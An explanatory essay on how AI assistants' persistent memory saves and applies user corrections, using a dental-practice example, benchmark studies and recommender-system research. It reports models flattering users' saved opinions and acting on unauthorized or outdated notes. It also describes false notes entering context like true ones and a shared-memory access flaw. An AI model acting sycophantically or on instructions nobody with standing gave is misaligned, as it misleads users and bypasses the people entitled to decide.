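# Whose corrections an AI assistant should keep in its memory

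## How a correction outlasts the conversation

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks using a large language model, a system that developers train on text to produce more text. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Users often correct their assistants. A correction is anything a user says or does to indicate that the assistant's belief, behaviour or saved note should be different.

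The first AI assistants lost a correction when the conversation ended. Current assistants have persistent memory, which means anything that carries information into later conversations, whether saved notes, a store that several people share, or changes to the model itself. The writer is the person whose correction the assistant saves, and a reader is anyone whose later answers it affects. They are often different people, so it matters whose corrections an assistant keeps, how widely it applies them, how much weight it gives them and how someone can undo them.

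### The context window and the weights

The context window is the text a model can use when it produces a reply. It holds the instructions from the operator (the business or developer that deploys the assistant), the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Google's table of Gemini subscription plans lists a window of 1 million tokens. A user who types "no, the meeting is on Tuesday" adds those words to the window, where they can affect the next reply. A new conversation starts with a new window that doesn't contain them.

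The weights are the numbers inside the model that determine how it turns the text in the window into a reply. A large model has many billions of them. Developers set the weights during training, and chatting does not change them. Everyone who uses the same version of a model uses the same weights.

Most of what companies sell as "memory" works by saving text and inserting it into the context window of a later conversation, without changing the model's weights. When OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT in February 2024, the software developer Simon Willison showed that the hidden instructions at the start of every conversation described a tool named "bio". The model could send a line of text to that tool, and the line then appeared in its context in future conversations. By 2025 ChatGPT was also placing details of earlier chats at the start of each new one. Claude that year instead began with an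 empty window and had two search functions, one for finding past conversations on a subject and one for listing recent ones.

A saved note enters the model's context window as ordinary text. Willison quotes the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, who point out that language models process sequences of tokens and have no mechanism for marking some as more privileged than others. A false note therefore enters in the same form as a true one.

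### Four places where a correction can end up

Suppose the staff of a dental practice share one assistant. They ask it about opening hours and who does which job, and use it to draft messages to patients and prepare price quotes. In one week it receives five corrections from different staff members: "call me Sam"; "we close at five on Fridays, not six"; "Priya no longer handles invoices"; "this painkiller is safe at double the dose"; and "send quotes without asking the manager".

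A correction can last only as long as the conversation in which a user typed it. The assistant can instead save it in that user's own notes, which it sees in all of that user's later conversations, or in a store that the whole team shares. The developer can also train on the conversation, so that the correction helps change the model's weights. OpenAI's help article *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business workspaces. Developers also train on users' ratings of answers, which requires no saved note.

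Where a correction is kept largely determines its scope, meaning the people, tasks and times it applies to. The table shows five corrections, each assumed to be mistaken in some way: Sam was logged in as a colleague, the early closing was for one Friday, Priya is away for two weeks, the claim about the painkiller is false, and the manager never agreed to give up checking quotes.

| Correction | This conversation only | One user's notes | The team's store | The weights |
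|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Call me Sam" | One chat uses the wrong name | The colleague is "Sam" until she fixes it | Everybody may become "Sam" | Strangers might now and then be "Sam" |
| "We close at five on Fridays, not six" | One patient hears the wrong time | One receptionist keeps turning patients away | The whole desk stops booking the last hour | Other practices' patients could hear the wrong time |
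| "Priya no longer handles invoices" | One invoice goes astray | One person's invoices bypass Priya after her return | All invoices bypass her | Her name and job could reach strangers |
| "This painkiller is safe at double the dose" | One patient is in danger | So is every patient whom that person advises | So is every patient of the practice | So is anyone who asks about the drug |
| "Send quotes without asking the manager" | One quote goes out unchecked | All of one person's quotes do | Everybody's quotes do | The model may skip approvals at other businesses |

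The number of wrong answers from a mistaken note is roughly the number of users it reaches, times how often each of them asks, times how long the note stays in memory. If a receptionist asks about Friday hours twice a week and the error remains for four weeks, a note in that receptionist's own memory produces 8 wrong answers. The same note in a store shared by eight people who ask equally often produces 64. An error trained into the model's weights can reach every user, although one remark among millions of training examples will usually have a much weaker effect than a note quoted in the context window.

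The harm depends only partly on scope, because the painkiller claim can injure somebody within a single conversation. A narrow scope also causes problems when the correction is right. If the practice really does close at five every Friday and the assistant saves this for only one receptionist, the others will keep telling patients it closes at six.

### The path of a saved note

Five steps separate the correction "Priya no longer handles invoices" from the answer a colleague receives a month later, and the outcome can change at any of them.

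The software first has to identify the remark as worth keeping. Sometimes the user types "remember this"; otherwise the system selects what to keep. ChatGPT does this with a background process called "dreaming", which picks out useful information from a user's chat history, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. ChatGPT and Gemini can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, so a remembered "fact" about Priya could come from an email sent by a supplier who has never used the assistant.

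The assistant next rewords the correction. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, describes asking Gemini in Afrikaans to remember two cats and then finding the fact in English in Gemini's summary of its memory. The meaning survived in that case, but a short paraphrase could easily turn the remark about Priya into "Priya has left accounts", and might drop "until the 14th" if the speaker had added it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Tag, its assistant for teams, describes memory as "a curated note, not a transcript", and advises users to keep saved instructions short because long entries crowd out the rest.

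Then the system applies its admission rule, which determines whether it saves the claim in the note, holds it back, asks for evidence or refuses it. Companies' published rules for consumer assistants mostly concern privacy and misuse. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics by default, and it never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. Gemini refuses information when Google's systems detect a possible breach of Google's terms of service, according to *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. These rules would keep a receptionist's diagnosis out of Claude's memory by default, but they include no test of whether Priya has stopped handling invoices.

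What the system stores alongside the text matters as much as the text. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, write a saved note as five items:

w = (a, c, s, t, p)

Here *a* is the agent that writes the note, *c* its content, *s* its scope, *t* its place in time and *p* its provenance, meaning its source and what it was derived from. This format was designed for groups of AI agents, programs that act with some independence, so *a* stands for a program. In the dental practice one assistant writes every note, so *a* would always have the same value. The record is useful there only if it also names the person who spoke.

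Margalit and colleagues call it "provenance collapse" when nobody can trace a note to its origin. It is technically avoidable. In MemClaw, a commercial memory service, they built 50 chains of notes, each four derivations deep, and recovered every chain with the correct writers. They did not test other services. Consumer products seem to keep less information about where a note came from. When Anthropic published a prompt for moving memories from another assistant to Claude, it asked for the date of each entry only "if available" and for the user's own words "where possible", as Willison recorded in March 2026.

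A missing source makes it hard to distinguish what caused an answer from what justifies it. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace the evidence behind AI agents' actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction and observe that a false memory item can cause an action without supporting anything. If the assistant relies on the note to tell a hygienist that double the dose is safe, the note explains the answer but isn't evidence about the drug.

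The last step is retrieval. A simple system fetches whichever notes are closest in meaning to the question. Margalit and colleagues argue that a shared memory must also account for who is asking, what the rules allow that person to see and which version of a fact is current. Their tests found that MemClaw missed one of these checks. When a program requested a note by its ID number, the service verified which customer organisation the program belonged to, but not whether the note was meant for that program or its group. The operator fixed this during the study.

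Retrieval also fails when a note exists but has no effect. According to OpenAI's own figures, relayed by Windows Report, ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and its adherence to preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Even the newer system missed about one fact in six and disregarded more than one in four preferences, such as "call me Sam".

### What ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do in late 2026

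All three assistants save things both when the user asks and without being asked. Until August 25, 2026, Claude summarized conversations after they ended and refreshed this synthesis every 24 hours. It now saves separate topics while the user is still chatting, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, so a remark can affect the very next conversation. The same update gave Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer tasks such as preparing documents, the same memory as the chat, so a correction made in passing can turn up in a budget or a slide deck. The memory is shared only when Cowork runs in the cloud, not on the user's own computer.

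Claude's memory is on by default for individual plans. For business customers, it used to be off by default for each member, but it is on by default in most organizations created since October 31, 2026. Gemini's use of past chats is also on by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*.

A user who wants a correction to stay in one conversation has to plan ahead. In Claude, the user can turn memory off for a single chat, but only before sending the first message, and a search from another conversation can still find that chat. ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, though they may use existing ones unless the user chooses otherwise at the start. In Gemini, the user can turn personalization off for a chat, but Gemini may still use that chat to personalize others, according to Google's help article on Personal Intelligence, the company's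 name for these features.

Companies have not always let users read their notes. Willison quotes Mikhail Parakhin on the early days of memory in Microsoft's Bing, when the team planned to show people their profiles, found that they took offence at lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and hid them. Today users of all three assistants can inspect and change at least part of what the software holds:

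- Claude lists its notes by topic, and the user can open, edit or delete each one.
- ChatGPT offers a memory summary that accepts typed corrections. OpenAI warns that it may leave things out. A "Sources" label under a reply can show which chat, note, file or email contributed, though again not always all of them.
- Gemini gained a similar Memory summary in November 2026, with a history of changes, as Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, reported. Google officially limits it to adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge could open it from a free account abroad.

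Deleting a note takes more work than editing one, because the same information may be in several places. In both Claude and ChatGPT, deleting a chat can leave behind the note that came from it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant bring up a subject less often but deletes nothing at the source. For information from a connected app, Google tells Gemini users both to delete the chats that mention it and to disconnect the app, since Gemini could get the information again from either one. When Ellis told Gemini to remove the two cats from its memory, it could no longer give the number of cats, but it still had a record that Ellis had changed something about cats.

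At work, administrators control some of these settings. They decide whether memory is available in ChatGPT workspaces, and they control the activity settings on Google work and school accounts. In Claude's business plans, the owner of the organization's account can turn memory off for everybody but cannot view or edit a member's individual notes. The audit log does not record members' edits to their notes, though exports of the organization's conversation history do include the notes. If the dental practice used one of these Claude plans, each of the five corrections would stay with the person who made it.

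Claude Tag works on the opposite principle. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* explains that it launched in June 2026 for the workplace chat service Slack, where anyone in a channel can give it tasks. It keeps one set of notes for each channel rather than for each person, and anyone in the channel can save, read, correct or remove an entry. From a public channel, Claude can also save notes for the whole workspace, which it then reads in every channel, including private ones. An owner of the organization's account can view, edit and delete all these files, but Anthropic doesn't describe a step where an owner approves a note before it takes effect. A receptionist in their first week could tell Claude to remember "send quotes without asking the manager" for the channel, and the manager would find out by reading the channel or asking Claude to list its notes.

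## What a user is entitled to correct

The new receptionist can save that instruction, but whether they may decide how the practice checks its quotes depends on their standing. Standing is a person's entitlement to decide a given matter for a given set of readers.

A person can have standing to correct the assistant on some matters but not others. Sam can decide what the assistant calls Sam. The manager can decide whether quotes need a second look for the whole desk, but not what the assistant calls Sam. Having standing is also different from being right. A receptionist might remember the Friday closing time when the manager has forgotten it, but the manager still sets the hours.

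### Five kinds of correction

Whether a person is entitled to make a correction depends mostly on what the correction is about. The table sorts the five corrections from the dental practice by kind. None of the five was a fact about the speaker, so the table adds a sixth, from a hygienist who wants help laying out instruments.

| Kind of correction | Example | Who can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A preference about oneself | "Call me Sam" | Sam |
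| A fact about oneself | "I'm left-handed" | The speaker, on most matters |
| A fact about other people or a shared matter | "We close at five on Fridays, not six"; "Priya no longer handles invoices" | Whoever sets the hours or assigns the work |
| A fact about the world | "This painkiller is safe at double the dose" | Nobody: it depends on the evidence |
| A standing instruction | "Send quotes without asking the manager" | Whoever controls the action, here the manager |

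A standing instruction tells the assistant what to do whenever some situation comes up ("standing" here just means "lasting").

Someone at the practice decides when the desk closes and what Priya's duties are. If the manager announces that the desk closes at five on Fridays, then it does. But no announcement can make a double dose of a painkiller safe, so nobody has the authority to decide that claim, and even the dentist can only offer better evidence about it.

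One sentence can contain both a preference and a factual claim. Liu and Ding (2026), in *What to Admit and How to Present*, give the example of a user who prefers brand A because its battery lasts longer. Their system separates the preference from the claim about batteries, and the user can settle only the preference. "Call me Sam" also assumes that the person typing owns the account, which was false at the dental practice. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) instead ranks stored claims by how much of an assistant's conduct they govern, from descriptions up to permissions.

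A preference is not an instruction, though the two are easy to confuse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* that a user who dislikes sales pitches has not authorized an assistant to turn them down. They wrote 160 scenarios in which an assistant proposes a lasting arrangement, such as declining cold sales pitches without asking first. In one version of the history the user accepts, and in another the user moves on without answering. When the situation comes up again, the assistant should act if the user accepted and otherwise ask.

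Chen and colleagues tested four models with six memory set-ups, including one with no memory, and gave credit only when a system got both versions in a pair right. The best combination got 23% of pairs right. When users had accepted an arrangement only for certain situations, the best combination respected the limit in 43% of pairs. All four models were lightweight, so larger ones may do better. Using the same model on both tests, the memory system LangMem scored 75% on tracking users' changing preferences but 23% on telling accepted proposals from ignored ones, so poor memory in general doesn't explain the result. If the assistant had suggested sending quotes unchecked and the receptionist had changed the subject, the assistant could later mistake a note of that exchange for the receptionist's own instruction.

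### The case for the narrowest scope

An argument for keeping corrections narrow runs as follows:

1. A saved correction should bind only those people for whom its writer may speak.
2. People may speak for their own preferences.
3. That alone does not entitle them to settle facts about the world or about other people.
4. So an assistant should save each correction at the narrowest scope that serves it.

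Here, a note binds readers when it changes the answers they get without any further check. A note can also just inform them. For example, the assistant might tell a colleague that one receptionist reported a five o'clock closing on Monday, and leave the colleague to ring the manager. The argument restricts notes that bind but still allows many that only inform.

The premises establish only an outer limit on scope, so they don't support the conclusion that the scope should stay well inside it. The manager may speak for the whole desk about letters to patients, but a passing remark about one letter shouldn't necessarily change everybody's letters. The argument needs a further premise, that a wider scope has drawbacks even when the writer has standing. That seems right, since a wider scope spreads any private information or mistakes in the note further.

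Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, a paper from Amazon, put part of this into a formula. For each saved entry *e* they require

Aud(*e*) ⊆ G(*e*) ∩ D(*e*)

The audience, Aud(*e*), is the set of combinations of user and AI agent that may read entry *e*. It has to lie inside both G(*e*), the combinations for which the entry is valid, and D(*e*), the combinations it can reach without exposing the user it came from. Suppose Priya tells the assistant that she can't do invoices for two weeks because of an operation. Her absence from invoicing matters to everyone at the desk, but she may want only the manager to know about the operation.

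Standing adds another set, the people for whom the writer may speak. A note can bind only readers who are also in that set. Wang and colleagues had little need to consider standing because their agents worked on tasks such as programming and spreadsheets, where an automatic test showed whether an attempt had succeeded. No such test can check a note like "Priya no longer handles invoices", so the assistant can only judge it by whether the writer is in a position to know or decide.

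Their results also count against reading "narrowest" too strictly. In their main experiment, simulated users worked with seven AI agents. When each lesson stayed with the user and agent that had produced it, success rates were 4.3 percentage points higher than with no memory. When the system could also share lessons across users, across agents or with everybody, they were 16.3 points higher. Much of the gain came from other people's experience. On tasks that only different users with different agents had tried before, keeping every lesson private added 1.6 points, while the system that could also share lessons added 13.9.

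Putting everything into one common store also worked poorly. Even when that store could draw on users' private material, agents followed only 15% of the preferences users had stated earlier, compared with 11% with no memory and about 90% with several scopes.

The word "serves" matters as much as "narrowest", because a fix for a bug in a shared program serves everyone who uses it, and the Friday closing time serves the whole desk. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that notes should be private by default and shared only deliberately. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) says that the record in a shared store must also identify the writer's authority, the versions that readers can see and how widely a correction applies.

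### Personal notes in the wrong places

An assistant can use a note in tasks where it doesn't belong, even if the note never leaves its writer's account. Two benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions for comparing models) measure how often this happens.

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 500 samples, each with 4 to 16 notes about an invented user followed by a question. In 200 samples, some notes came from a part of the user's life irrelevant to the question. In another 200, the notes recorded strong opinions or a flattering self-image, and the question called for a neutral answer. These samples test for sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with a view because the user holds it, whatever the evidence. Answering the remaining 100 questions required the notes, so a model could not do well by ignoring its memory. Another model graded the answers.

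The median model failed on 53% of the samples with unrelated notes and 97.8% of the samples with opinions. GPT-5.2 did best, failing on 4% and 59%. In one sample, a user asked for deep-sea documentaries, and models brought up the user's fear of deep water. In another, a user wanted a punk musician for a comic book, and models gave the character the user's own corporate career and typewriter collection.

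An ordinary user would meet these failures less often than the figures suggest. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for notes and questions that made models fail, and they counted a sample as failed if any one of three answers was bad. GPT-5.2 failed 59% of the opinion samples by that count, but 36% on a single answer. Some samples are also debatable. In one, an author writing a book on astrology and relationships asks which signs of conflict a chapter should explain. An astrological answer counts as a failure, although the author quite possibly wanted one. The newest models tested date from December 2025, so later ones may do better.

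The notes do seem to cause most of the failures, though. In a smaller test, the researchers swapped each user's notes for somebody else's, and failure rates on the opinion samples fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven complete memory systems. Each took notes on a conversation of about ten turns and then answered a question. The benchmark has five tasks. Three check whether an assistant can keep a note from determining the answer when the question is factual, when the note doesn't fit the present situation, and when better evidence contradicts the note. A fourth checks whether the assistant can find the current version of a preference that has changed, and the fifth checks whether it uses a preference when it should.

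On questions of fact, every memory system made the two main models less accurate. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 74% right without a memory system and between 56% and 63% with one. The share of its answers that followed the user's mistaken belief rose from 19% to between 32% and 43%. The much weaker Qwen3-8B fell from 49% right to between 26% and 36%. For three of the systems, Xiang and colleagues found that about 61% of errors across the benchmark occurred even though the system had retrieved the relevant information.

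The samples that test whether a note fits the situation often involve other people. One user normally wants the cheapest way to travel but is now planning a trip with tired parents and has a bad knee to consider. Another likes to decide quickly and is chairing a committee with a week left to choose a venue. In the answer Xiang and colleagues reproduce, the assistant recommends running the committee in the user's style. The user can speak for that style, but the other committee members never agreed to it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrongly followed the user's preference in 15% to 22% of such cases, depending on the memory system, and Qwen3-8B in 23% to 57%.

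Limiting notes by topic helps with some of this. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted each user's notes under headings such as health, finance and family. On PersistBench, this cut failures from unrelated notes by 8.8 percentage points on average, but sycophancy fell only from 96.5% to about 95%. Strict filters can also block helpful notes. When Pulipaka and colleagues let through only notes whose meaning was very close to the question, failures from unrelated notes fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful note rose from 20% to 97%.

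A plain instruction involves the same trade-off. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash not to let preferences override evidence. When the model had the whole conversation in context, the instruction raised its accuracy by 32 points where a preference conflicted with the evidence, but lowered it by 17 points where the model should have used the preference.

False claims are harder to contain than stray preferences because they are usually on topic. Liu and Ding ran four of the MemSyco-Bench tasks, with 300 samples each, through a filter that classified each question as being about the user, a third party or the world, and then determined which notes could enter the context window. Overall failures fell by 6.7 points with one version of the filter and 8.8 with another, though both also left out more preferences that would have helped. When a saved claim contradicted the evidence given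 to the model, the claim misled it in at least 82% of cases under every wording they tried, including headings that stated what each note could be used for, compared with no cases when the model had no memory.

Limiting how widely a correction applies does little to prevent harm from a claim like "this painkiller is safe at double the dose". Saving it as one hygienist's belief is more accurate, but given Liu and Ding's evidence, that label may not prevent the harm either. Keeping the claim out of any answer about doses would be safer.

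### Hard cases

The premises are easy to accept for "call me Sam". Other cases put more strain on them.

Users are entitled to speak for their own preferences even when they misjudge them. For example, a receptionist asks for one-line answers and then, nearly every time, asks for the details those answers left out. The receptionist is still entitled to set that preference, since they bear the inconvenience and can change the setting at any time.

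A preference's scope is less clear when someone else receives the result. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the saved preferences of invented users, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname, and had them write to tax agents, lenders and courts. When human annotators had judged a preference unsuitable, the models still applied it in 38% to 86% of cases. Instructing the models to leave out unsuitable preferences cut the rate from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2. Users are free to put jokes in a letter to a court clerk, but liking jokes in chat is poor evidence that they want to, so the saved preference should apply only to chat until they extend it.

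When a user's preferences change, the newer statement should normally override the older one, since the user has to live with the answers now. In one MemSyco-Bench sample, a user who used to dislike music theory asks to study chord progressions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the outdated preference in 16% of such cases when given the whole conversation, and in 22% to 49% when it relied on a memory system. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, "authority confusion", in which recall tests reward an assistant for retrieving a fact whether or not that fact should still affect what it does.

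Some people want an instruction to hold even after they change their minds. Someone who is trying to stop gambling may tell the assistant never to help with betting because they expect to ask for that help later. The instruction and the later request both express the user's own preferences, so the user's authority over those preferences doesn't settle which one the assistant should follow. One workable rule is to keep the earlier instruction in force only if the user said at the time that it should survive a change of mind, and to let them cancel it after a delay.

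A hygienist with twenty years at the practice knows which gloves tear and which laboratory delivers late. The model has probably never read about either, so its own view is worth little. This is compatible with the argument that having a say over one's own preferences is not enough to settle such facts, because long experience is evidence. Colleagues would lose something if the assistant kept that evidence from them, so it could pass on the remark as a report, under the hygienist's name.

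Expertise is a less reliable guide when a question goes beyond what the expert has seen. One PersistBench user is a lead software engineer with 15 years of experience who considers daily stand-up meetings a waste of time. When the engineer asked what a proposal for a team's daily workflow should include, models endorsed that view without giving a balanced account. The engineer may well be right about that team, but anyone weighing the proposal would also want to hear the case for stand-ups. The average failure rate was 92% on samples where the notes claimed expertise.

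Users who correct an assistant about their own illness are the best authority on where it hurts, but they can be quite wrong about why, so it helps to record the symptom and the explanation separately. The assistant can note "My stomach hurts after I take it" as stated and "so I'm allergic" as what the patient suspects. It should also consider what harm a mistake could do. A patient who wrongly believes they have an allergy may miss out on a suitable drug, whereas one who wrongly believes that a double dose is safe may take it.

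Applying a user's correction about health only to that user's conversations does not protect them if the correction is wrong, because they are the person at risk. Health had the lowest rate of sycophancy of the subjects in PersistBench, but the rate was still 89%.

Keeping a correction in one user's notes makes sense only if one person uses the account. If a parent and child share one, a six-year-old who tells the kitchen speaker "call me Captain" may change how it greets the whole family. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls for identity boundaries on shared devices and a record of each important entry's owner, source, date, and changes.

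Even if a smart speaker recognized every voice, it would also need a record of who can speak for whom. A parent can speak for a young child about food allergies or bedtime, but not the reverse. This changes with age, because a fifteen-year-old has a say in matters that a six-year-old does not. A note such as "no videos after seven" therefore needs an owner, a person it applies to and a review date.

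The premise about whom a correction may bind protects the people who read a saved note, but the people the note describes need protection too. If a user tells the assistant that "Priya no longer handles invoices" while Priya is away, she may never read the note. Even if the assistant saves it for only one receptionist, it takes work away from Priya, who neither wrote the note nor saw it.

Rewording the note would solve much of the problem. The receptionist has no authority over Priya's duties but has some over how the assistant handles the receptionist's own messages. "Copy Tom in on my invoices until the 14th" meets the immediate need, keeps Priya informed and then expires. If the change is meant to be permanent, the manager can confirm it for the whole desk.

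## Corrections a user states and corrections a system infers

A receptionist who types "copy Tom in on my invoices until the 14th" is stating a correction. Often users instead click a thumbs-down, ask for another version of a letter, or delete its second paragraph before sending it. The system then has to infer what was wrong with the answer, if anything was.

Feedback is explicit when a user gives it to tell the system something, and implicit when the system infers it from an action that had another purpose. Researchers apply these terms differently. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, for example, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) use "implicit" for complaints that users make during a chat. They labelled 109 real conversations and found that feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in the later turns of long ones.

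### From "remember this" to silence

The table ranks six signals from the most explicit to the faintest.

| Signal | What it is evidence of | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember this: we close at five on Fridays" | The user wants a note saved | The user is mistaken, or means only this Friday |
| "No, five, not six", in passing | The user thinks the answer is wrong | The remark concerns one letter, or the user is testing the assistant |
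| A thumbs-down | Something about the reply displeased the user | The reply was wrong, unwelcome, too long or slow, or the user's finger slipped |
| Asking for a new answer | The user wants another version | The user is curious, or likes to choose from several |
| Rewriting the output | The user wanted different words here | The user learned something new, or knows the recipient |
| Silence | Very little | The user was satisfied, gave up, missed the error or fixed it by hand |

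Explicit feedback can carry little information. A thumbs-down shows that the user disliked a response, but not what they disliked about it. An edit isn't addressed to the assistant, but it contains the exact words the user preferred. Developers use both kinds of signal. OpenAI has trained on thumbs ratings, and the code editor Cursor learns from which suggested edits users keep. However, an edit is poor evidence of how widely a correction applies. If a receptionist changes the desk's Friday closing time from "six" to "five" in a letter, the desk may close at five every Friday or only on that one.

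Silence is hard to interpret partly because some users don't know they can object. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) surveyed 300 American adults for *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* and found that 44% did not know YouTube had a "Not interested" button.

### What one thumbs-down is worth

Suppose a hygienist asks whether double the dose of the painkiller is safe, the assistant says no, and the hygienist clicks thumbs-down. Either the answer was wrong, or it was right but unwelcome. Bayes' rule gives the odds between those two explanations after the click:

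odds after = odds before × P(thumbs-down | wrong) ÷ P(thumbs-down | right but unwelcome)

Suppose users click thumbs-down on 20% of wrong answers and 15% of answers that are right but unwelcome. If the two kinds of answer were equally likely before the click, the odds that a thumbs-down answer was wrong are 0.20 ÷ 0.15, or 4 to 3, a probability of about 57%. An assistant that saved "that answer was wrong" after every such click would be mistaken three times in seven.

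The probability that an answer is wrong depends more on the assistant's prior reliability than on a thumbs-down. If the assistant is usually reliable about drugs, so that only one disputed answer in ten is wrong, the same thumbs-down raises the probability of an error from 10% to about 13%. The absence of a thumbs-down has even less effect. On these figures, 80% of wrong answers and 85% of correct but unwelcome ones get no thumbs-down, so its absence lowers a 50% probability of error only to about 48%.

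A thumbs-down is much better evidence that the user was displeased than that the answer was wrong. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, 100 are right but unwelcome, and 800 are right and welcome. If users click thumbs-down on 20 of the wrong answers, 15 of the unwelcome ones, and 8 (1%) of the welcome ones, then 35 of the 43 clicks (81%) fall on answers that were wrong or unwelcome, but only 20 (47%) fall on wrong ones. A system could reasonably respond to a thumbs-down by asking, "Was that wrong, or just not what you needed?"

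A stated reason is evidence that a correction is right if people give reasons more often when they are right. If users name a specific error after 12% of wrong answers and 2% of right but unwelcome ones, and the two kinds of answer are equally likely beforehand, then naming an error raises the chance that the answer was wrong from 50% to about 86%. The gap will be much smaller on some subjects. For example, a hygienist who is sure about the double dose would probably give a reason even if they were mistaken.

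### What the buttons collect

The design of a feedback form affects which complaints reach the developer. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Of these, 76% had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had rated a regenerated answer against the original, and 29% had written a comment. The survey targeted people who had given feedback, so the figures overstate how common feedback is among all users.

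The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to help develop AI, comment on their own use of it, or report a technical fault. Social and ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this partly to the interface, which collected feedback from one person about one reply at a time. Users could not discuss a problem with each other, complain as a group or change a rating later. If ChatGPT kept giving patients the wrong closing time, each person at the dental practice would have to report it separately, and someone who clicked thumbs-down on a correct answer could not undo the rating.

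The survey can't show how much the buttons shaped the complaints, because everyone used the same ones. The respondents were mostly under 35, and 41% had used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT, so they might have cared mainly about performance regardless of the form. By May 2024, ChatGPT's form offered categories after a thumbs-down instead of an open text box. A list of categories can separate errors from dislikes if it includes both, but users may not report a problem that isn't listed.

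People who don't use the buttons are missing from the data. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the three options and said why, the most common reason was that they hadn't known the options existed.

### Evidence from YouTube, TikTok and Twitter

Recommender systems, which choose the videos or posts a person sees, have relied on clicks and viewing time for much longer than assistants have. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports the best-known test of whether users can correct these systems, an experiment by Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed an extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and randomly assigned each volunteer one version of the button. One version did nothing. Each of the others sent YouTube either a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove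 the video from the user's watch history.

Between December 2021 and June 2022, 22,722 people took part in Mozilla's study, and 6,147 of them rejected at least one video. Research assistants then judged whether later recommendations resembled the rejected videos. According to Tubefilter (2022), the rate of bad recommendations was 39% with a button that did nothing and 22% with "Don't recommend channel", the most effective control. These rates come from pairs of videos that Mozilla considered high-risk, so they don't apply to an ordinary feed.

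Liu, Wu and Resnick got a very different result for "Not interested" in August 2022. They ran 139 simulated accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or anti-religious topic, then used one method 40 times to try to get rid of that topic.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in homepage recommendations on the topic (Liu, Wu and Resnick) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
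| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30–45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

Persistence probably explains much of the difference. The Mozilla volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each and went on using YouTube as they liked. The simulated accounts kept rejecting a single topic and watched nothing else in the meantime. Where the recommendations appeared also matters. None of the controls significantly changed the suggestions beside a playing video, which Mozilla counted along with those on the homepage.

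A weak response to one click may be reasonable. Someone who rejects a video about a broken hip may be tired of medical videos or just dislike that one. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that a single rejection need not remove a whole topic. "Don't recommend channel" has a clearer scope, and YouTube largely respected it. After the simulated accounts used it, at most 2% of their homepage recommendations were on-topic videos from channels they had rejected. Most of the remaining unwanted videos came from other channels.

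YouTube has since removed the dislike button from Shorts, its short videos, Oberoi (2026) reported in October in *YouTube's war on the Dislike button appears to be far from over*. On regular videos, the button has moved into a menu, but only for people viewing their own uploads, according to Schenck (2026) in *Put down your pitchforks*. A system that learned from dislikes could easily mistake the removal of the button for an improvement in the videos.

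A newer experiment on TikTok compared explicit and implicit feedback directly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave simulated accounts identical viewing histories and then had them behave differently. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them, and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". In 10 of 15 further runs on cooking, fitness and sports betting, the "Not Interested" button reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did. Users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold on a video to find the button.

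After 200 videos, some of the accounts started watching their old topic again. The topic made a significant comeback in 11 of 15 runs where the account had only skipped videos, and in 5 of 15 where the account had used "Not Interested". Watching again is evidence of interest, so TikTok had some reason to respond. But a person who has rejected betting videos 30 times and then watches one late at night might not want that lapse to outweigh the rejections.

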